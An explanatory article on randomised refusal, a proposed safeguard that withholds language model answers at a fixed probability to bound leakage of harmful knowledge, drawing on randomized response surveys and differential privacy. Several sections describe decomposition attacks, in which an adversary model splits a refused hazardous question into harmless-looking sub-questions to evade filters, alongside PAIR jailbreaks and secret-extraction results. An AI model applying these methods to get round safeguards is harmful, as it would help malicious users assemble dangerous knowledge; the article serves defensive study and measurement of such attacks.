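# Randomised refusal: withholding language model answers at a calibrated rate to bound harmful leakage

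## Why a service might refuse at random

Randomised refusal is a proposed safeguard for services that let the public question a language model. The service shows each answer with a set probability, regardless of what the answer contains, and otherwise sends a fixed safe reply, such as an empty string. It sets the probability low enough to keep the average amount of harmful information leaked per question below a chosen limit. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapted the idea from survey research and data privacy.

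Services already refuse selectively. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and many services add a filter, a classifier that reads the request or the draft answer and blocks it if the score passes a threshold. Random refusal applied to every question lacks this selectivity and is as likely to withhold a soup recipe as advice on fraud. The argument for it starts with questions that selective refusal handles badly.

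### Questions with two uses

A dual-use question is one whose answer is useful for both honest and harmful purposes. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of fraud against elderly people. A well-trained model will refuse to help with the fraud itself. It will explain how people come to trust a stranger, and it should, because new care workers and bank staff learning to recognise swindlers want to know this. But someone planning the fraud can ask the same question, along with a handful of others that look innocent, and combine the answers. The service had no reason to block any one of those answers, yet together they may give the user most of what the refused answer would have contained.

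The usual safety tests miss this because most of them measure resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model to produce text it would normally refuse, and score each reply as harmful or not. Glukhov and colleagues call the attacker in such tests a security adversary, who succeeds by getting the model to produce a particular kind of text that anyone can check afterwards. An inferential adversary wants to learn something and does not care which replies it comes from.

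Making the filter stricter does not fix the yes-or-no verdict, because the filter then refuses the care worker along with the fraudster, who typed the same words. Judging a user's whole history at once works only if the service can see that history. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) point out in *A False Sense of Safety*, the first version of the same paper, that users can open separate conversations, register several accounts and spread their questions over several models. So it makes more sense to ask how much a reply helps than whether it is harmful, and this requires a unit of measurement.

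### Belief, information and nats

The unit comes from information theory, and its use here depends on treating probability as a degree of belief. Suppose someone draws a card from a shuffled pack of 52. A player who has not seen the card gives each possibility a probability of 1/52. If the player is then told that the card is red, the probability of each red card doubles to 1/26 and the probability of each black card falls to 0.

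Information theory measures the gain as the logarithm of the ratio of the new belief to the old. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A gain of one nat means that a belief has grown by a factor of e, about 2.72, and equals about 1.44 bits, the unit for base-2 logarithms. The doubling above is a gain of ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Successive gains add up, so learning that the card is red and then that it is a heart, which doubles the belief twice, gives a gain of about 1.39 nats.

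Before asking, the player does not know which reply will come, so the worth of a question has to be an average. Mutual information is that average. Write X for the unknown card and Y for the reply:

I(X; Y) = Σ_y p(y) Σ_x p(x | y) ln [ p(x | y) / p(x) ]

The inner sum is the expected gain from one particular reply, and the outer sum weights each reply by its probability. Asking "Is it red?" gains the player 0.69 nats whichever reply comes. Asking "Is it the ace of spades?" gets a yes one time in 52, which raises the player's belief in the ace from 1/52 to certainty and gains 3.95 nats. The other 51 times, the player gains about 0.02. The average is 0.095 nats, roughly a seventh of the gain from the colour question. Glukhov and colleagues describe an inferential adversary as someone who plays Twenty Questions well, and they use the game to make the same point. When the secret is a number from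 1 to 100, asking whether it lies in the lower half is better than asking whether it is between 1 and 10, because nine times out of ten the second question gets a no that rules out very little.

The ace example shows that an average can be small even though one possible reply reveals the whole secret. Now suppose the person holding the card flips a coin, answers the colour question after heads and stays silent after tails. The listener learns nothing about the card from silence, so the mutual information falls by half, to 0.35 nats. Randomised refusal relies on this scaling, although its own measure, leakage, counts only gains in belief about harmful answers.

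### A coin in the interview

Survey researchers were using chance in this way decades before language models existed. In *Randomized Response*, Warner (1965) wanted to estimate what share of a population belongs to a group, A, whose members would rather not admit it. Asked directly, some of them refuse to answer and some lie. Warner proposed giving each respondent a spinner that points to group A with probability p and to group B, everyone else, with probability 1 − p. The respondent spins it out of the interviewer's sight and answers only yes or no to whether it points to their own group, so the interviewer never learns where it stopped.

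Take p = 0.75 and 1,000 respondents, 200 of whom belong to the sensitive group A. For about 150 of those 200 the spinner points to A, and they say yes. It points to B for about 200 of the other 800, and they say yes as well. The interviewer counts 350 yeses and works backwards:

share in A = (share of yeses − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1) = (0.35 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.2

That is the right figure for the population, but the interviewer has learned much less about any single person. Of the 350 who said yes, 150 are in A, so a yes raises the interviewer's estimate of the chance that the respondent is in A from 20% to 43%. The respondent is still more likely to be outside the group. Two ordinary coins would work as well as a spinner. The respondent answers truthfully if the first lands tails and otherwise flips the second to pick yes or no, which also produces the true answer three times in four.

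Randomising makes the estimate less precise. At p = 1/2 the replies carry no information, and at p = 1 the method is an ordinary interview. For p = 0.75 and a true share of one half, Warner calculated that the interviewer needs about 400 respondents to match the precision of 100 fully honest direct interviews. The method is therefore worth using only where people would otherwise lie. In one of Warner's cases, there are 1,000 respondents, the true share is 60%, and a tenth of group A lies in a direct interview. The randomised estimate then has 40% of the direct estimate's mean squared error at p = 0.7, but 1.6 times as much at p = 0.6.

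Mangat (1994), in *An Improved Randomized Response Strategy*, observed that only one of the two replies needs to be deniable. In this scheme everyone in group A says yes, and only the others use the spinner. With the numbers above, 400 people say yes, half of them from A, so a yes remains deniable. A no proves that the speaker is outside A, which Mangat assumes nobody minds revealing. Because this scheme adds less noise, the standard error of the estimate in this example drops from 3.0 to 2.1 percentage points.

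Glukhov and colleagues name Mangat's scheme as their inspiration. Their method shares its one-sidedness, since they worry only about users who grow more confident in a harmful answer, but the deniability does not carry over. In the survey, chance alters the reply itself, so a yes remains ambiguous. In randomised refusal, chance decides only whether the answer appears, and any answer that appears is the model's own, in full. Benign users are also worse off than Warner's interviewer, who recovers the lost precision by asking more people, because a user with an empty reply has nothing to average.

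### Why deleting names failed

Randomised refusal also descends from differential privacy, which grew out of failed attempts to anonymise data. Organisations used to publish records about people after deleting the names, believing that nobody could then be identified. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes two cases where people were identified anyway. Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a nameless data set by matching it with the public voter roll. Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov identified Netflix subscribers from nameless film ratings by comparing them with the Internet Movie Database.

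Publishing only totals does not solve the problem. Someone who learns how many people in a database have a medical condition, and how many people not named X have it, can subtract to find out whether X has it. The blog post *Why Privacy Needs Composition* describes an employer who receives only aggregate figures from the health insurer but can learn about a new employee by comparing them. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) shows that an outsider can also breach privacy by combining anonymised data that different organisations publish independently about overlapping populations, such as two hospitals with some of the same patients.

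A data holder could log past questions and refuse any that would complete such a subtraction. Dwork and Roth see two difficulties with this. Deciding whether a set of questions is dangerous can be computationally infeasible, and a refusal can itself disclose information if the holder refuses only when the true answer would be revealing. The second difficulty is probably the best short reason for refusing at random, because a refusal that doesn't depend on the answer reveals nothing about it.

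Differential privacy, which Dwork introduced in 2006, relies on randomness instead of sorting safe outputs from unsafe ones. It requires enough randomness that any given output is almost equally likely whether or not a particular person's record is in the data. A parameter, ε, sets how close the two probabilities must be, and a smaller ε means more privacy but less accurate answers. Because the guarantee weakens predictably as answers are combined, a data holder can treat it as a budget. That budget eventually runs out, and Dwork and Roth stress that too many overly accurate answers destroy privacy under any method. They describe the aim of the research as postponing this.

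### From databases to model answers

Glukhov and colleagues think AI safety is now roughly where privacy was before 2006, with filtering single replies playing the role that deleting names once did. The diagnosis is persuasive because in both fields people judged each release separately, while the harm came from combining them.

The parallel is looser for the remedy. In a database, the secret (one person's record) is separate from the useful product (a fact about the population), so noise can hide the record while leaving the population fact mostly intact. In the answer to a dual-use question, the harmful and useful information may be the same sentence. Randomised refusal also adds no noise to what it releases. The closest approach in Dwork and Roth's book is one they discuss under the label "just a few", in which the data holder publishes a random selection of records in full and accepts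 that the people in it lose their privacy. They present differential privacy as the alternative for those who do not accept that loss. Even Mangat's scheme, which Glukhov and colleagues describe as differentially private, does not meet the strict definition, because a person in group A never says no.

The refusal rule first appeared in a preprint on 2 July 2024. Four of its five authors had already argued that censoring model outputs has fundamental limits, in a position paper with Yarin Gal that ML Anthology, an index of machine learning research, lists under the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The preprint gives the rule in the main text, but the formula mistakenly takes the larger of two numbers instead of the smaller. Taken literally, it would mean the service never refuses. On 30 October 2024, Glukhov and colleagues posted a revision titled *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*,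 which corrects the formula and keeps the rule in the main text. The version they presented in April 2025 at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) moves the rule to an appendix and keeps the more general results, which apply to any mechanism that limits leakage, in the main text.

Every version of the rule comes with a proved bound, whereas most safety tests report a success rate, which is only a count. In a small example in the July preprint, Glukhov and colleagues took 30 questions about illegal activities from an existing test set and put them to Meta's Llama 2, which gave a relevant answer to one. They then had a less restrictive model, Mistral, split each question into harmless-looking parts, put the parts to Llama 2 and assemble the replies. Raters found a relevant answer to all 30. However, Mistral also gave relevant answers to all 30 when it answered the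 parts itself, and to 20 without any splitting, so much of the knowledge may have come from Mistral rather than Llama 2. The raters were also not outsiders, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the result.

A bound needs no test set and covers every question and every prior belief in the class that the proof considers, including attacks that nobody has yet devised. It assumes that the safe reply teaches nothing and that the service has not underestimated the most that one answer can teach. It also limits an average number of nats, which is not the same as limiting how many malicious users succeed. Randomised refusal so far has only the bound to support it, because the experiments in all three versions test attacks on models protected by training, filters or both, and none tests random refusal.

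## Measuring how much an answer leaks

Glukhov and colleagues give each kind of adversary its own score. For a security adversary, who wants forbidden text, write q for the request, a for the model's output and T_q for the outputs that the service forbids in reply to q. The score is:

s(q, a) = 1 if a is in T_q, and 0 otherwise

The model counts as secure only if no request scores 1. Some jailbreak tests score a request by checking whether the reply opens with a compliant phrase, and others compare a second model's rating of the reply with a threshold.

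For an inferential adversary, who wants knowledge, q is the harmful question itself, which the adversary may never put to the model. A_q is the set of impermissible answers to it, and h is the record of what the adversary has asked and read so far. The adversary starts with some degree of belief in each possible answer (the prior) and has a revised belief after reading h (the posterior). The score is a sum over the impermissible answers:

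s(q, h) = Σ_{a in A_q} p(a | h, q) ln [ p(a | h, q) / p(a | q) ]

This measure covers only harms that come from knowledge. A reply that would pass every filter can score highly if it gives the adversary new information. A threatening letter that the user could have written unaided scores zero, however shocking it is, so an operator who wants to catch such letters still needs the yes-or-no score.

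### Leakage for a single answer

When a harmful question has one impermissible answer, the sum has one term:

leakage = posterior × ln(posterior / prior)

The logarithm is the ordinary gain in belief, measured in nats. Glukhov and colleagues multiply it by the posterior because the gain alone can be the same in very different cases. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so both gains equal ln 9, or 2.20 nats. But the first user is now nearly sure of the answer, while the second should still put the odds against it at about 110 to 1. Multiplying by the posterior gives a leakage of 1.98 nats in the first case and 0.02 in the second. Glukhov and colleagues also considered counting how often the adversary's best guess changes from wrong to right, but thought this too coarse because it ignores changes in confidence.

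One of their own test cases shows the formula at work. A small language model, Mistral 7B, played the adversary on a multiple-choice question. At first it gave the right answer a probability of 10% and a wrong one 84%. It then put three harmless-looking questions to a larger model, and after reading the replies it gave the right answer 98.5%:

0.985 × ln(0.985 / 0.10) = 0.985 × 2.29 ≈ 2.25 nats

None of the three replies stated the answer. When the same adversary model tried a jailbreak on the same question, the probability it assigned to the right answer rose to 80%, a leak of 1.66 nats.

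The maximum leakage is −ln(prior), reached when the posterior is 1. With a prior of 0.10 the maximum is 2.30 nats, so the three replies leaked almost as much as possible. If a reply lowers the belief, the logarithm turns negative, but the posterior that multiplies it shrinks too, so the leakage never falls below −prior/e, or about −0.04 nats for a prior of 0.10. A service therefore can't offset one revealing reply with a few misleading ones.

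### Expected leakage

Because a model's replies vary from one run to the next, a limit on leakage has to apply to an average. Expected leakage weights each possible record h by its probability:

expected leakage = Σ_h p(h) Σ_{a in A_q} p(a | h, q) ln [ p(a | h, q) / p(a | q) ]

Mutual information has the same form, except that its inner sum includes every answer, harmless ones too. Suppose a swindler thinks four schemes are equally likely to be the one that works. Only scheme A would work, and the swindler's beliefs about the other three are considered harmless. If a reply convinces the swindler that scheme B would work, the total gain in belief is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, and mutual information counts all of it. Leakage counts only the term for scheme A, whose probability has dropped to zero, so the leakage is zero. Glukhov and colleagues argue that zero is the correct result, because a provider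 has no reason to worry about a user who has become confident in a permissible answer, whereas a limit on mutual information would treat the exchange as a failure of the defence.

Harmless facts count as leakage when they point towards the harmful answer. If the reply correctly rules out schemes B and C, the belief in A doubles to 0.5 and the leakage is 0.5 × ln 2, or 0.35 nats. Counting only impermissible answers also has a drawback. In the scheme B example the swindler believes something false, and a service could keep its leakage at zero by lying to everyone about such matters. The measure would not include the harm to honest users.

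A single reply can have slightly negative leakage, but the October 2024 preprint includes a proof that expected leakage is never below zero. For one answer, the curve x ln(x / prior) bends upwards, so by Jensen's inequality its average value is at least its value at the average posterior. If the average posterior equals the prior, that value is prior × ln 1, which is zero.

The argument that posteriors average out to the prior assumes that the adversary updates correctly and also forecasts correctly how likely each reply is. The definition, however, averages over the replies the model really gives, which an adversary may forecast badly. In the swindler example, if the model always names the working scheme, A, the swindler still sees only one chance in four of hearing "A". On that forecast, the expected leakage is a quarter of ln 4, or 0.35 nats. But the model will name A every time, so the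 average over its real replies is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. A service that wants to know how much this swindler will learn should use the larger figure.

### The multiple-choice experiments

To calculate leakage from an experiment, a researcher needs a prior, a posterior and a known right answer. Multiple-choice questions supply all three, because a language model assigns a probability to each option before it picks one. Glukhov and colleagues took theirs from the 4,157 public questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A test made of dangerous facts would itself be dangerous, so the questions cover knowledge that precedes such facts, is closely related to them or is a component of them. Academics and consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations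 checked each one. Li and colleagues caution that a high score does not prove a model is unsafe, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows. They consider a low score more informative, because it suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to help someone cause harm.

For the conference version, Glukhov and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of two safety classifiers flagged as unsafe. This left 126 on biology, 283 on chemistry and 335 on cybersecurity, all of which the experiment's filters would have blocked if the adversary had asked them outright. Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo, all small models, served as the adversary. Each first gave its probabilities for the answer options, then had up to six exchanges with a larger target model and gave its probabilities again. Classifiers screened the requests and the replies, and the adversary received nothing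 if any classifier raised a flag.

Two of the four target models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, had ordinary safety training. The others were DeRTa, which had extra training in refusal, and a copy of Llama 70B that had gone through unlearning, which is further training meant to remove hazardous knowledge. For comparison, the adversary models also used PAIR, an automated jailbreak that repeatedly rewords a request to try to get a direct answer.

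Harmless-looking questions leaked more on average than PAIR did, set off the filters less often and more often turned a wrong guess into a right one. Unlearning had cut the unlearned model's accuracy on the full set of hazard questions from 66% to 37.5%, yet the leakage persisted. This is evidence against treating a low test score as a sign of safety, although the test of unlearning was weak because Glukhov and colleagues lacked the resources to tune the procedure and applied it only to biology and cybersecurity material.

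The preprint reports a separate and smaller experiment, with 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions, Llama 3.1 70B as the only target and two adversary models. It ran the attack five times on each question. These are its mean leakages, with standard errors:

| Adversary model | Approach | Biology | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 |
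| Mistral 7B | PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmless-looking questions | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 |

Harmless-looking questions do better in all four comparisons, and the difference is statistically significant in all except Mistral 7B on chemistry (p = 0.32).

If someone's belief starts at 25%, the level of blind guessing, a mean leakage of 0.95 nats would raise it to about 81%, and 0.43 nats would raise it to about 55%. These figures assume natural logarithms, but neither version of the paper gives the base. A footnote in the conference version equates an entropy of 0.25 with a top probability of about 0.97, which fits base 2 better. If the preprint's means are in bits, the final beliefs are closer to 67% and 47%.

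These experiments could underestimate the true leakage because the adversary models often asked poor questions. Glukhov and colleagues describe many attempts that failed because a question left out context that the target needed, and others where the adversary repeated the forbidden question. The experiments could also overestimate leakage, since neither version has a control in which the adversary model answers its own sub-questions. Working through a problem in steps often helps a model even without outside help, so some of the gain may have come from the extra steps and not from the target.

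Both experiments measured what gets past filters and trained refusals, and neither tested randomised refusal. All the models date from 2024, so the means are best read as a historical demonstration that leakage can be measured.

### Later measurements

Later researchers have mostly changed either the questions or the unit. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) found a problem with the questions in Li and colleagues' set: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them without refusing. Glukhov and colleagues had kept only the questions that classifiers flagged, but a classifier's flag is weak evidence that a provider would want to withhold the answer.

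Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder test. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that safety-trained models refuse, that weak models get wrong and that strong models without such training can answer. This left only 50 biology questions and some on cybersecurity. They measure uplift, the share of questions an attacker gets right with a strong model's help minus the share a weak model gets right alone. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 1% of the biology questions correctly when asked directly. A weak model got about half of them right by putting harmless-looking sub-questions to GPT-5 and combining the replies. Fifty questions is a small sample, but the gap is far too wide to be chance, and it suggests that stronger refusal training had not prevented this kind of attack by the time of GPT-5.

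Uplift is a cruder measure than leakage because it counts a guess made with 51% confidence the same as one made with 99% confidence. But it does not require trusting a model's probabilities.

*Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) also uses bits, but estimates the mutual information between what a user sees in one reply and a property the attacker wants to learn, such as whether a jailbreak will succeed or what a hidden instruction says. Across seven models, the number of queries that adaptive attackers needed was almost exactly inversely proportional to the information leaked per query. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries, while those who also saw the model's full reasoning needed a few dozen.

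The pattern is useful to a provider deciding what to display, but the theorem behind it is too strong as stated. It puts the minimum number of queries at log2(1/error) divided by the bits per query. When the two answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely, a reply that settles it carries one bit, and one query is enough to be certain. Yet the formula gives a minimum of nearly seven queries for a 1% error rate. The measure also differs from leakage. For jailbreaks, it tracks progress towards making the model misbehave, which is a security adversary's goal, while leakage tracks progress towards a harmful answer.

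The cleanest recent measurement comes from privacy research. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, then tried to infer it from their replies to unrelated requests. They picked each number at random, so they knew both the right answer and the correct prior. For a two-digit secret, their best attacks reduced the uncertainty from 6.64 bits to 0.54 bits on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 bits on Claude Opus 4.6, although both models refused every direct request for the secret. A secret number is a much simpler target than hazardous knowledge, and the prior for a real harmful question can't be known as exactly. Still, the study shows that models from 2026 can leak heavily through replies that contain nothing objectionable.

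### Reading a belief

The Claude result also shows a problem with any score based on stated probabilities. The best attack recovered every two-digit secret in the test, but the probabilities it gave always left at least two bits of uncertainty. Its guesses were much more accurate than those probabilities implied, so someone who acts on the best guess can do more harm than such a score indicates.

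In their 2024 experiments, Glukhov and colleagues measured the beliefs of models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and models this small may be poorly suited to the task. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) compares a model's single stated probability with a fuller estimate of its belief, inferred from many responses. For the most capable models, the stated probability recovered over 90% of the fuller estimate's predictive power. For weak models it was a much worse summary, and even the fuller estimate was less closely related to how the model acted. Glukhov and colleagues used the probabilities a model assigns to its next word instead of asking for a number, so the finding applies only loosely to their work, but it is a reason to prefer strong adversary models in any new test.

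Multiple-choice questions also distort the prior. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) showed in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions in Li and colleagues' set right, compared with about 25% for blind guessing. They built a more robust subset of 868 questions by dropping every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. If an adversary model picks up on such cues, its prior reflects skill at taking tests as well as knowledge of the subject. It also benefits from seeing four options that include the right answer. A real malicious user starts without them, so the real prior may be far lower and the possible leakage far higher.

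Leakage depends on the person asking, even when their prior is measured perfectly. Suppose an answer raises a novice's belief in a harmful claim from 0.01 to 0.30. The leakage is 1.02 nats. If the same answer raises a near-expert's belief from 0.60 to 0.99, the leakage is only 0.50 nats, but the near-expert is the one who can now act. Glukhov and colleagues encounter a version of this problem when comparing adversary models, and warn that different starting probabilities make the comparison hard to interpret. A service therefore has to decide which priors it wants to guard against.

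### Which answers count, and how much

To use the formula, someone must also specify which answers are impermissible. That is easy in a multiple-choice test, but a real question may have thousands of acceptable wordings and several partly correct answers, which makes leakage hard to measure. Even for their multiple-choice test, Brown and colleagues took the right answer to be whatever three strong models agreed on. Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, tried using automated graders to judge how much sensitive information remained in free-form answers. No grader that scored all the criteria together met the standards Mahato had fixed in advance. Scoring each criterion separately worked better, but only on answers that Mahato had edited in controlled ways.

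Finally, the formula treats all impermissible answers alike. A nat about a minor detail counts as much as a nat about the one missing step in a dangerous plan. Existing leakage measures can account for such differences. Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2022), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, measure leakage by the factor by which a reply increases the adversary's expected gain from guessing, and the analyst chooses how to value a guess. *Generalised Entropies and Metric-Invariant Optimal Countermeasures for Information Leakage under Symmetric Constraints* (2018) gives each secret its own coefficient, based on how much its disclosure matters. A service could weight each term of the sum in the same way, but it would then have to grade harmful answers by severity as well as decide which ones are harmful.

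Such weights would still not capture what a user does with a belief. *Bayesian Adversarial Privacy* (2026) works through a case in which someone publishes a yes-or-no fact after flipping it with a certain probability, much as Warner's respondents did. When that probability is 3/13, an honest reader learns something useful, but the adversary's best decision and expected loss are the same as with no information. A small leak can also matter more than a large one. If a swindler will go ahead only when a scheme seems more likely than not to work, a reply that raises that belief from 0.001 to 0.20 leaks 1.06 nats and doesn't change the swindler's decision, while a reply that raises it from 0.45 to 0.55 leaks 0.11 nats and leads the swindler to go ahead.

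## The refusal rule and its proof

Whatever its faults as a measure of harm, leakage is a number, and the refusal rule needs only one such number: the worst-case leakage, or the largest expected leakage from one unprotected answer. Glukhov and colleagues take the largest value over every question a user might ask and every prior belief that the service wants to guard against. If the service sets a leakage limit of ε nats per question, the release probability is:

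t = min(ε / worst-case leakage, 1)

When a question arrives, the model drafts an answer. With probability t, the service shows the user that draft unchanged. Otherwise it sends a safe reply, chosen uniformly at random if the service keeps several. The service makes a new random draw for each question, and the leakage limit applies to each question separately. If no answer can leak more than ε on average, t equals 1 and the service always shows the draft.

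The service doesn't need to recognise harmful questions, because it flips the same coin for every question. It doesn't need to keep t secret either, and publishing t is probably wise, since a user who doesn't know about the coin may take an empty reply as a sign that they are close to something harmful.

The theorem covers one harmful question at a time. To cover many, a service has to use the largest worst case among them, and the limit then holds for each question separately. An answer that bears on two harmful questions may therefore leak up to ε about each.

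### Why the limit holds

The proof compares what a user learns from a refusal with what they learn from an answer. Here p(a) is the user's prior belief that a is the answer to the harmful question, and p(y | a) is the probability that the model replies y if a is true. We assume for now that the model never drafts a safe reply itself.

A refusal has probability 1 − t whichever answer is true. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief on new evidence, then gives:

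p(a | refusal) = p(a)(1 − t) / Σ_b p(b)(1 − t) = p(a)

The factor 1 − t cancels and the beliefs p(b) sum to 1, so the user's beliefs don't change. The ratio of new belief to old is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the refusal leaks nothing.

When the coin lands heads, the same cancellation happens with t:

p(a | y shown) = p(a) t p(y | a) / Σ_b p(b) t p(y | b) = p(a | y)

A visible answer therefore teaches as much as it would have taught without the coin. The coin changes only how often this happens. If L is the expected leakage of an unprotected answer to the user's question, the average over both outcomes is:

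expected leakage = t × L + (1 − t) × 0 = t × L

L is at most the worst-case leakage, and t times the worst-case leakage is at most ε. That completes the proof.

Glukhov and colleagues reach the same result in slightly fewer steps because they assume the first step. Their theorem supposes that the service has some replies with zero leakage for every harmful question and every prior belief considered. The calculation with Bayes' rule shows that for a refusal to be such a reply, its probability and its text must be the same under every possible answer.

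The proof still holds in the previous section's case, where a swindler underrated the model's accuracy and so learned more than their own forecast implied. The coin multiplies the forecast average and the true average by the same t, so the service only has to use the same kind of average when it works out the worst case.

### What an average permits

In the multiple-choice example earlier, an adversary's belief in the right answer rose from 10% to 98.5%, a leakage of 2.25 nats. That took three replies. Suppose that a single answer could teach as much, that this is the worst case, and that the service sets ε at 0.1:

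t = 0.1 / 2.25 ≈ 0.044

The service answers about one question in 22 and refuses the rest. The user who gets the answer learns all 2.25 nats, more than 22 times the limit, but the other users learn nothing, so the average is 0.1 nats.

A stricter rule would cap the leakage from each released reply at 0.1 nats. Someone whose belief starts at 10% could then reach at most about 18%. Randomised refusal can't satisfy this cap at any release probability above zero, because it releases replies unaltered. Warner's survey does satisfy a cap of this kind. With the spinner at 0.75, a yes or a no changes the odds that any respondent belongs to the sensitive group by a factor of at most three. The survey achieves this by adding noise to the reply itself, which suits a one-word answer. A legal explanation or a piece of code with random errors would be of little use.

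The two rules distribute the same leakage very differently. Suppose 10,000 would-be swindlers each ask one question, each starting from a belief of 10%, and each reply under the cap leaks the full 0.1 nats:

| | Randomised refusal | Cap on every reply |
|---|---|---|
| Swindlers who learn something | about 444 | 10,000 |
| Belief afterwards | 98.5% for those 444, 10% for the rest | about 18% for everyone |
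| Swindlers who end above 50% | about 444 | 0 |
| Sum of all the rises in belief | about 393 | about 763 |
| Total leakage | 1,000 nats | 1,000 nats |

Which column is worse depends on how belief turns into harm. If harm grows in proportion to belief, randomised refusal does about half as much damage for the same number of nats. The leakage formula counts few nats for the first small rise in belief and many more for later ones, so 1,000 nats produce a larger total rise when they are spread thinly, as they are under the cap. If a swindler acts only when a scheme seems more likely than not to work, the cap prevents every fraud, while randomised refusal allows 444.

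Bounding an average is right when the harm consists of many separate wrongs, none of them disastrous, and the total matters most. Small-scale fraud fits this description fairly well. A service with millions of users will never stop all of it, but cutting the number of swindlers who get help from 10,000 to 444 is a real gain.

Average leakage is the wrong thing to bound when one success is already too many. At t = 0.044, if sixteen malicious users each ask one question, the chance that at least one gets the full answer is better than even. With a hundred users it is about 99%. The same problem arises with any answer that is easy to copy, since the one user who receives it can post it for the others. The average is then a very poor measure of the harm, even though it accurately measures leakage from the service.

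For such cases t is a more useful figure than ε. A user who asks one question learns nothing with probability at least 1 − t, however badly the service has misjudged the worst case. If the real worst case is three times the estimate, the expected leakage may be three times the limit, but the service still answers only 4.4% of questions. This share depends on the estimated worst case as well as on ε. When ε is 0.1, the service answers one question in 22 if the estimate is 2.25 nats, and one in two if it is 0.2 nats.

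### Refusals that give the answer away

The first step of the proof requires that the chance of a refusal not depend on the answer. Reading each draft answer and withholding only the harmful ones would avoid refusing 21 questions out of 22, but the proof would no longer hold.

Suppose a swindler asks whether scheme A works and thinks yes and no are equally likely. Only "yes" is impermissible. A filter reads the draft answer, lets "no" through and blocks "yes". A swindler who knows how the filter works will read a block as a yes. The swindler's belief that the scheme works then rises from 50% to 100%, which leaks ln 2, or 0.69 nats, as if the service had said yes. The swindler expects this to happen half the time, so the expected leakage is 0.35 nats, the same as with no filter.

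Adding a coin helps only if it is the same coin for both answers:

| Chance of showing "yes" | Chance of showing "no" | Belief in "yes" after a refusal | Expected leakage (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | no refusals | 0.35 |
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.35 |
| 10% | 50% | 64% | 0.15 |
| 10% | 10% | 50% | 0.035 |

The third row is easy to misread because it looks like a cautious version of randomised refusal. Its refusals leak 0.11 nats on top of the 0.035 nats from its visible answers. Counting only the visible answers would give the same leakage as in the last row.

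Databases have the same problem, as Dwork and Roth warned. Shmatikov's lecture slides, *Query Auditing*, include two examples credited to Kobbi Nissim. In the first, a database holds three secret numbers, and an auditor denies any question whose answer would reveal one of them. A user asks for the sum and gets 15. The user then asks for the largest number, and the auditor denies the question. That answer would reveal an individual value only if all three were equal, so the denial reveals that each number is 5.

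The second example has three numbers between 0 and 100, and the auditor wants to stop anyone from learning a number to within 1. The user asks for the sum of the first two and the auditor denies the request, so the user knows that both are close to 0 or both are close to 100. The user then asks for the sum of the second and third and gets 50, which rules out the high pair. The first two numbers must therefore lie between 0 and 1, and the third between 49 and 50. The user has learned all three to within 1, even though the auditor denied the dangerous question and the one answer it gave was harmless on its own.

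*Dynamic Enforcement of Knowledge Based Security Policies* describes a similar problem in terms of an attacker's belief. Its policy rejects a question if the answer would lead the attacker to assign a probability above 15% to someone's real age. But if only one possible age would trigger a rejection, the rejection reveals that age. The remedy is to check every age the person could have and reject the question if any of them would trigger a rejection, so that the decision doesn't depend on the real age.

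The general condition comes from *Denials leak information* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2014), which calls an auditor simulatable if someone without access to the database could predict its decisions. In Shmatikov's account, that person may use the new question and the earlier questions and answers, all of which the user has already seen. A denial that the user could have predicted teaches the user nothing. Randomised refusal meets a slightly looser form of the condition, since anyone can predict the probability of a refusal, though not the result of each coin flip.

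The service may vary the release probability with the question, because the user knows what they asked. For example, it could answer every request for a soup recipe but only one in 22 questions about winning a stranger's trust. The proof works for each question separately, using that question's worst case instead of the overall one.

Varying t in this way can itself leak the secret. Suppose four schemes are equally likely to be the one that works, and the service, which knows that it is scheme A, answers 10% of questions about whichever scheme works and 90% of questions about the others. If a swindler who knows this policy asks about scheme A and gets a refusal, the swindler's belief in A rises from 25% to 75%, a leakage of 0.82 nats. This happens because the service used the secret to set the odds, even though it never looked at a draft. To be safe, it must use the same t for all four questions,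 and more generally it must set t from things the user already knows, such as the wording and the topic. The worst case for a question therefore has to cover every answer the question could have, including the false ones.

### Whether a safe reply teaches nothing

Several studies from 2026 show that harmless-looking text can reveal a secret, which seems to threaten the assumption about safe replies. The most thorough is by Fairoze and colleagues, who tested secret numbers. Besides the two-digit secrets described earlier, their best attack recovered all four digits of a number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases, compared with 1 in 10,000 for blind guessing.

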